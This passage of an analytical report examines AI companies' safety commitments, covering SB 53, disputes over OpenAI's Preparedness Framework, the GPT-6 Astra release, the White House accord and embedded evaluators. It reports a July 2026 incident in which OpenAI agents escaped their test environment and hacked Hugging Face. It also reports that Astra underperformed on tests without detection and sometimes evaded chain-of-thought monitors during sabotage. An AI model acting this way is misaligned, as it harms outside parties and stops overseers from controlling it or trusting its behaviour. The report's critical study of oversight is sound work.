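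One explanation is that the people who run Anthropic care about safety, and that their concern affects the company's conduct more than any particular rule does. That would also help explain its comparatively good benchmark results. Another is that outside pressure mattered. Anthropic announced the measures eleven days after its stock market debut, during a wave of criticism from safety researchers and shortly before a new Congress that was expected to regulate AI. King's work on the chemical industry suggests that such pressure often makes self-regulation effective. Both explanations may be right, and one episode isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

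The delay also weakens Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise. In February Anthropic warned that a company pausing alone could make the world less safe, but in November it paused alone and presented this as an example for the industry. The two positions are compatible, because a six-week delay is much less risky than an open-ended one. But the delay suggests that Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, such as a fixed minimum delay whenever its safeguards fall short, without letting a competitor take the lead.

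Outsiders could check a promise of that kind in January. Amodei has said Anthropic will wait longer if it is "not satisfied" with its progress, but the company has not published the standard it will use to decide.

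## OpenAI: safety promises that became legal duties

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause without breaking any law. But large AI developers in California must now legally follow whatever safety framework they have in force, and the state can fine them if they don't. OpenAI is a good test of whether this requirement makes safety promises more reliable, because a watchdog group has accused it of breaking the law in February and September 2026.

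### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, when no such law existed, OpenAI made an unusually measurable promise. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. This mattered because computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run. In the White House pledge, signed the same month, companies promised only to "prioritize" research on societal risks.

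Outsiders still couldn't check the promise, because OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had secured by July 2023. It also set no yearly schedule, so it could have given the team almost nothing in the first year and still provided the full share by 2027.

In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI published no figures that could confirm or refute this. It dissolved the team that same month, less than a year into the four-year period. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, lists the team as the first of four safety teams that OpenAI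 closed in about two years.

OpenAI could argue that it gave the computing power to other safety researchers or would have provided most of it later. Nobody outside the company had the figures needed to test either argument, or the legal power to demand them.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, calls it the first US law to regulate developers of frontier AI. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must:

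- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage;
- follow that framework;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to the state.

The law also bars companies from making misleading statements about their compliance, according to Fortune (2026). California's attorney general enforces it and can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

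The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if someone is killed or injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company might therefore not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt.

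### Why the law may reward modest rules

Describing the companies' main duty, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose ..." This gives companies a reason to choose easy rules. Suppose two companies each test their models for dangerous abilities six times a year. One promised in its framework to test every month, and the other to test "as appropriate". The first has missed six tests and could face fines of up to $6 million if each counted as a separate violation. The second has complied with the law by doing the same testing.

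There are still good reasons to write a law like this. Legislators would find it at least as hard as the companies do to set precise rules in such a new field. The law also makes it harder for companies to abandon a rule quietly, because a company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The timing of some changes fits the incentive to write weaker rules. For instance, xAI removed its two numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect, though it had already broken one of them before the law applied. Anthropic loosened its framework in February but gave competition as its main reason. It is hard to tell how much the threat of fines influenced either company.

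OpenAI also did what a precise legal duty required, and no more, under a separate agreement with California from October 2025. The attorney general let OpenAI restructure its business on certain conditions. One was that the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI had to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes OpenAI because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

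The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies less choice. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories also send their framework and model reports to an EU office that can question them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, which can be much more than California's fines.

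Even so, the Code leaves the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list of tracked risks in 2025, and the Code brought back a version of it, called harmful manipulation. OpenAI responded by listing the risk, but it described its approach as "exploratory" and set no levels for it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, over its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation was based on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks, the first of its models to get that rating.

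For such a model, the framework lists safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. Fortune reported that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before release. OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed these safeguards only when cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing them.

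Both readings have some support in the text. The framework lists risks and safeguards in separate columns of a table. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model that could both hack and act alone might disable the company's other protections. The safeguard column has no such condition and requires the safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model rated High. OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, since a model that can't act alone for long is much less able to cause this kind of harm, but the Midas Project's reading is closer to the rule as written.

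OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it released with the model. It was therefore interpreting its rule while applying it, when it had an obvious interest in the outcome. An honest company could do the same, but a legal duty to follow a rule does little to restrain a company if it can settle unclear wording in its own favour on the day of a release.

### The July 2026 incident

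In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI that November. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

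OpenAI's own account supports part of the state's criticism. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all the training and other work in which its models could use tools, and had concentrated on the work it thought most dangerous. It later said, based on tests it ran after the incident, that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented it. If so, OpenAI already had effective protections but was not using them on these experimental models.

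Safety frameworks and system cards mostly concern released models, and this incident happened before release. The Preparedness Framework also covers some internal use, including large-scale internal use of models rated High for cyberattacks. But the public would have learned little from a finished product's system card about how carefully OpenAI was running its experiments.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also strengthened the barriers around its test environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. This is a different quantity from the 20% it promised in 2023, but it is a substantial amount of computing power, and OpenAI committed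 it without a specific legal order.

### A model rated "Critical"

Within weeks, OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework for the first time. Its next model, Astra, did so well on cybersecurity tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the July incident.

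The table shows what OpenAI did, according to its own documents.

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work on it that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that it would revise the Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
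| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

At the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI's 7 August post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announced stricter controls and a pause only on work that did not yet meet them. Astra training that met them could continue.

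This is probably consistent with the wording, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards. If OpenAI specifies them on the day it discovers the danger, it never has to stop completely. OpenAI also has to keep the risk low during development, but its own leaders decide whether it has done so, on the advice of an internal safety group.

The framework had no Critical standard ready to apply. ailabwatch had noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical models. A LessWrong post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, makes the same complaint and argues that outside evaluators should decide when a model has crossed a threshold, since OpenAI has a huge commercial interest in continuing. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of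 its models became Critical. But on 18 August, eleven days after it first raised the possibility, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 statement was not a firm promise, but the update would have been most useful before the company had a finished model to sell.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's safeguards had to stop criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. These are sensible aims, but OpenAI did not say how often a safeguard could fail before the model became too risky to release.

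It did publish several test results:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a simulation inspired by the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into decoy systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never tried.
- In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

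These are outcome measures, but they come from OpenAI, which designed the tests and trained the model. On 9 September, six days after the release, the company revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain more clearly how the decoy test related to the model's training. It also added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The same card reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's monitors check this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test without being caught, it succeeded, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI had made this kind of monitoring an important second line of defence after July, and it works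 less well on the more capable model.

OpenAI's conduct is better evidence that a framework can influence a company than most published policies are. It announced an unwelcome test result within a day, delayed some of its most valuable work and accepted higher costs. It did not publicly cite its clause on competitors as a reason to relax its safeguards. But the July incident had already forced OpenAI to tighten its security, and regulators were watching, so the framework was only one of several pressures on it. Outsiders can't check how much work it paused, although the assessors it has since agreed to admit may be able to check such things in future.

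### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents overlap but differ in what they cover and require.

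| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control |
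| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, except for manipulation |
| At the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No specific action; no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

The newer framework is broader and covers smaller disasters, but the older Preparedness Framework has the stricter rule for the most dangerous models, a duty to halt. A company worried about fines would have reason to keep that duty out of its legal framework, though this may not have been OpenAI's motive. It is unclear whether breaking the Preparedness Framework alone would now violate SB 53, because OpenAI has named the newer document as its framework under that law. However, OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices, so critics could argue that both should count.

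In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra. It said OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories and had not published any of these tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, also reports that the system cards for all three releases do not mention the tiers. If the state proved one violation for each model, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

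OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance, pointed to its system cards, and said the newer framework explained how its existing practices fit the legal requirements. OpenAI changed the Astra card again on 22 and 29 September, after the accusation, but did not mention risk tiers in its list of changes.

The commitment is weaker in the framework than in the Midas Project's account. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also wrote that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which is hard to do without placing the model in a tier. But there are no tiers for manipulation, so OpenAI could have assigned the model a tier in at most three categories.

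OpenAI promised to publish "details of these assessments", in system cards "or in other reporting", but it never explicitly promised to publish the tiers. A reader would reasonably expect the details to include the result, but OpenAI can argue that they don't have to. It may also have given the tiers to European regulators without publishing them, since companies don't have to publish everything in the reports they submit under the Code.

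For cyberattacks, the missing tier makes little difference. OpenAI copied its description of Tier 3 almost word for word from the Critical threshold, so anyone who knows Astra is Critical can infer that it is in Tier 3.

The missing tier for loss of control is more serious, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. A model belongs in Tier 2 if it can do long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and could "sometimes" avoid the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI published these findings but did not say whether they amounted to reliable evasion. To assign a tier, it would have had to decide that and defend its answer in public.

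The Midas Project has shown that OpenAI left out a result that its framework led readers to expect, but not that OpenAI failed to assess the risk. Much of the Astra card is about whether the model stays under control. OpenAI also described most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", which committed it to so little that a court might well find it had kept to its framework.

### What California's attorney general has done

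Attorney General Rob Bonta has focused on the July incident. He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November.

The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These older laws may suit the case better because they apply to harmful or misleading business conduct whether or not a company made promises in a safety framework. The unfair competition law also lets the state sue over violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still become relevant.

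The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough protection, misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state is seeking civil penalties and a court order. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

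According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Without details of each case, this alarming number could include anything from a serious attack to an agent briefly exceeding its permissions. There is also no comparable count for OpenAI's rivals, so the number can't be used to rank OpenAI against them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

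*OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom after the July incident to ask for a stronger version with independent audits and controls for shutting models down. An independent auditor could have found out whether OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control and whether it had the safeguards it described.

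## The 2026 White House accord and the first resident evaluators

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but it does not require an independent auditor to confirm that they do. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House they would have outside auditors check their safeguards, and in December the companies set a deadline for hiring them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside researchers internal access to examine their work, which may reveal more than the audits do.

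### What the companies signed

The agreement goes by two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It fills one page, plus a page of signatures. The companies made four promises, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail. In shortened form, each company will have:

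1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure problems are fixed.

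The promise about hacking followed a series of incidents, including OpenAI's in July. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

The 2023 White House pledge was broader, with promises on watermarking, bias and climate change. The new accord is mostly about who checks a company's safeguards. Unlike the Seoul pledge, it has no risk thresholds and no explicit promise to hold back a dangerous model.

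Donald Trump signed the accord on 29 September. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Huang and government officials reportedly helped shape the text. The companies therefore had a large part in writing the terms they agreed to meet.

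Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

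A promise without penalties can still have legal consequences. If a company falsely tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models, someone could sue it for misleading people. California already accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

### Dates for the promises

The September text had no deadlines. The job of following up went to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle advanced AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

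Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Another member, Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems to the government. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It is therefore unclear what they would do to a company that ignored the warning.

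On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

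The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. "Must" is too strong, because Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) reports that the White House said the companies "will aim" to do all of these things.

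### Turning the promises into indicators

Anyone scoring these commitments in February will have to decide what counts as keeping them. The one-or-zero scoring from the study of the 2023 pledge would work here, but it would give a press release and a working safeguard the same score, so the table below separates them.

| Commitment | Evidence that it is done | Done only on paper | What outsiders still can't check |
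|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team (31 December) | The company says who leads the team, how many people it has and whom it reports to, and describes a problem it found and fixed | The company gives an existing team a new name | Whether the team can overrule a manager who wants to release a model |
| External auditor (31 December) | The company names the auditor, the scope of its work and any other business between them | The company says it has hired "a leading firm" | How much the auditor can see, and whether the company pressed it to narrow the work |
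| Roadmap for technical controls (31 December) | The company publishes specific steps with dates, so that readers can tell if it misses one | The company promises to "continue strengthening" its controls | Whether the dates are later than the ones in its private plans |
| Minimum standards (31 January) | The company publishes the standards, including what counts as failing, and shows that it has applied them to a model | The company writes down what it already does and calls it a standard | Whether staff apply the standards to models that the public never sees |
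| Board committee review (31 January) | The company names the members, none of them executives, and reports what they concluded | The company announces that a meeting took place | What staff told the committee, and what they left out |

Suppose that on 31 January a company publishes a short blog post announcing a team, an auditor, a roadmap, a set of standards and a board meeting, with no details about any of them. A scorer who accepts any public evidence would give the company 5 out of 5, while one who requires the evidence in the second column would give it zero. However, the stricter scorer would also give zero to a company with a powerful safety team and a demanding auditor if the company published nothing about them. The 2023 scores had the same problem with model weights.

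None of the five indicators measures outcomes, so a company could satisfy even the strict version of all five while its models became easier to misuse.

The auditor indicator is the hardest to define. The September text allows an "auditor or evaluator", while the December list mentions only an auditor. Many companies already pay or invite outsiders to test what a model can do, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. The accord describes a different task, checking whether the company's controls work, so a company that only relabelled its existing testers as auditors would not have changed its practice.

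Some companies could also score well without doing anything new. OpenAI's safety framework already gave a board committee oversight of safety decisions, and Anthropic had announced its arrangement with outside evaluators seven weeks before the task force set the dates. To find out whether the accord changed anything, scorers would need to record what each company had in place before 29 September. They could also track Microsoft and Amazon, similar companies that didn't sign. That comparison group would be very small, but the 2023 study had none.

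Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before they need any internal standards for the auditors to check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline and still have no completed audit at the end of 2027. Faisal also notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are meant to monitor. The task force's 120 days end around 12 February, less than two weeks after the last deadline, so it will have little evidence if it tries to judge whether voluntary audits are working.

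### Who audits, and against what standard

The most detailed criticism of the auditing promise comes from Avani Desai, who has a financial interest in it. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the accord leaves out who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

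Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and is later hired to review them, in effect assessing its own work. The company could also agree a narrow scope with the auditor that leaves out the biggest risks, and customers might then mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent reviews of their work.

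Stricter rules on accreditation would bring Schellman more business, and could shut out small research groups that know far more about how AI models misbehave. Desai acknowledges that audits need both kinds of expertise. Readers can check the criticism against the accord, whose provision on outside assessment covers none of the three subjects.

The December commitment calls for each company to hire its own auditor, so the company will presumably choose and pay the people who judge it. Companies normally hire their own financial auditors too, but the law sets rules for those auditors and punishes them for serious failures. An AI auditor who wants to be rehired next year has an obvious reason to be lenient, and so far no comparable rules discourage this.

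The accord's audit standard is an even bigger problem. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended, so a company with weak controls would pass if they worked as designed. SB 53 has the same flaw, and certification under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar one.

A common standard would help. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body to test advanced models before the accord, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who took as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation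 that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business. An AI standards body without those powers would be much closer to Responsible Care, and the companies being audited would have a large say in the standard.

The board committee will receive the auditor's findings, but none of the accord's four points requires the company to publish them. If companies keep the reports private, an outside scorecard could record that an audit took place but not what it found. The committee might still act on a bad report, but the public would have to trust that it had.

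Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht two weeks before the signing that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her list included measurement standards, a duty to fix problems and a way to tell affected outsiders about failed tests. The accord covers part of her list, because the internal team and the board committee are supposed to make sure problems get fixed, but the company itself decides whether they have been.

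Other reactions largely followed people's existing views on regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between companies can reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves questions unanswered. Trump, who opposes new AI rules, defended self-policing by saying it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. If he is right, the auditors will find it hard too. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, also has a political stake, as he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

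### Evaluators inside the companies

Two signatories have given outsiders more access than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR had access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations that would assess the company from within.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
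|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto their reports | The assessors publish independently |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's terms apply only to METR. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

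Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access, but they can only report what they see, while bank examiners work for regulators who can order a bank to change what it does.

Such access can help most in checking whether a company does what its documents promise. Public scorecards can show whether a promised document exists, and anyone can run a benchmark on a released model, but conduct inside the company mostly becomes public when the company describes it or someone leaks it. On the day of the signing, for example, the New York Times reported, based on company emails it had seen, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. A scorecard based on published documents could not have revealed this, but an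 evaluator inside OpenAI might have read the warnings at the time.

Several disputes in the earlier case studies depend on facts of this kind. A resident evaluator with wide enough access could find out who can reach Anthropic's model weights, whether OpenAI ever gave Astra a risk tier for loss of control, and how much work OpenAI actually paused in August.

The New York Times report also shows why access isn't enough. OpenAI employees knew about the problem and raised it, and executives overruled them. An outside evaluator has no more power than an employee to stop an experiment, but it can tell the public, so its right to publish matters at least as much as its access.

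Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports is therefore a real concession. None of the twelve frameworks SaferAI graded included such a promise. Under SaferAI's rules, though, the announcement would earn no points unless Anthropic also wrote the promise into its policy.

OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations with a wider range of skills, including Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The arrangement's main weakness is the agreed scope. If the scope follows OpenAI's view of where the danger lies, the assessors could miss the same kinds of problems that the company's monitoring missed before the July incident. Delays matter too, since a report on a model's safeguards is much less useful once millions of people are using the model.

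Redactions are harder to judge from outside. A company has good reason to remove details that would help someone steal its weights, but readers can't tell a harmless cut from one that hides an embarrassing finding. They would need the evaluator to say whether it agreed with each redaction.

Resident evaluators can do less about the gap between a company's conduct and how safe its models prove to be. They may be able to test models before release and examine failures that never become public, but harm to users happens outside the company. METR could still help because it is present at both companies. If its access at OpenAI is broad enough, it could use the same method at both to count incidents and sort them by severity, including incidents like the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reported to California.

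Both arrangements are too new to judge fairly by their results. An early test could come in January, when Anthropic decides whether its security and alignment have improved enough to start training its next model. METR's staff may be able to see the unpublished standard for that decision and report whether the company met it.
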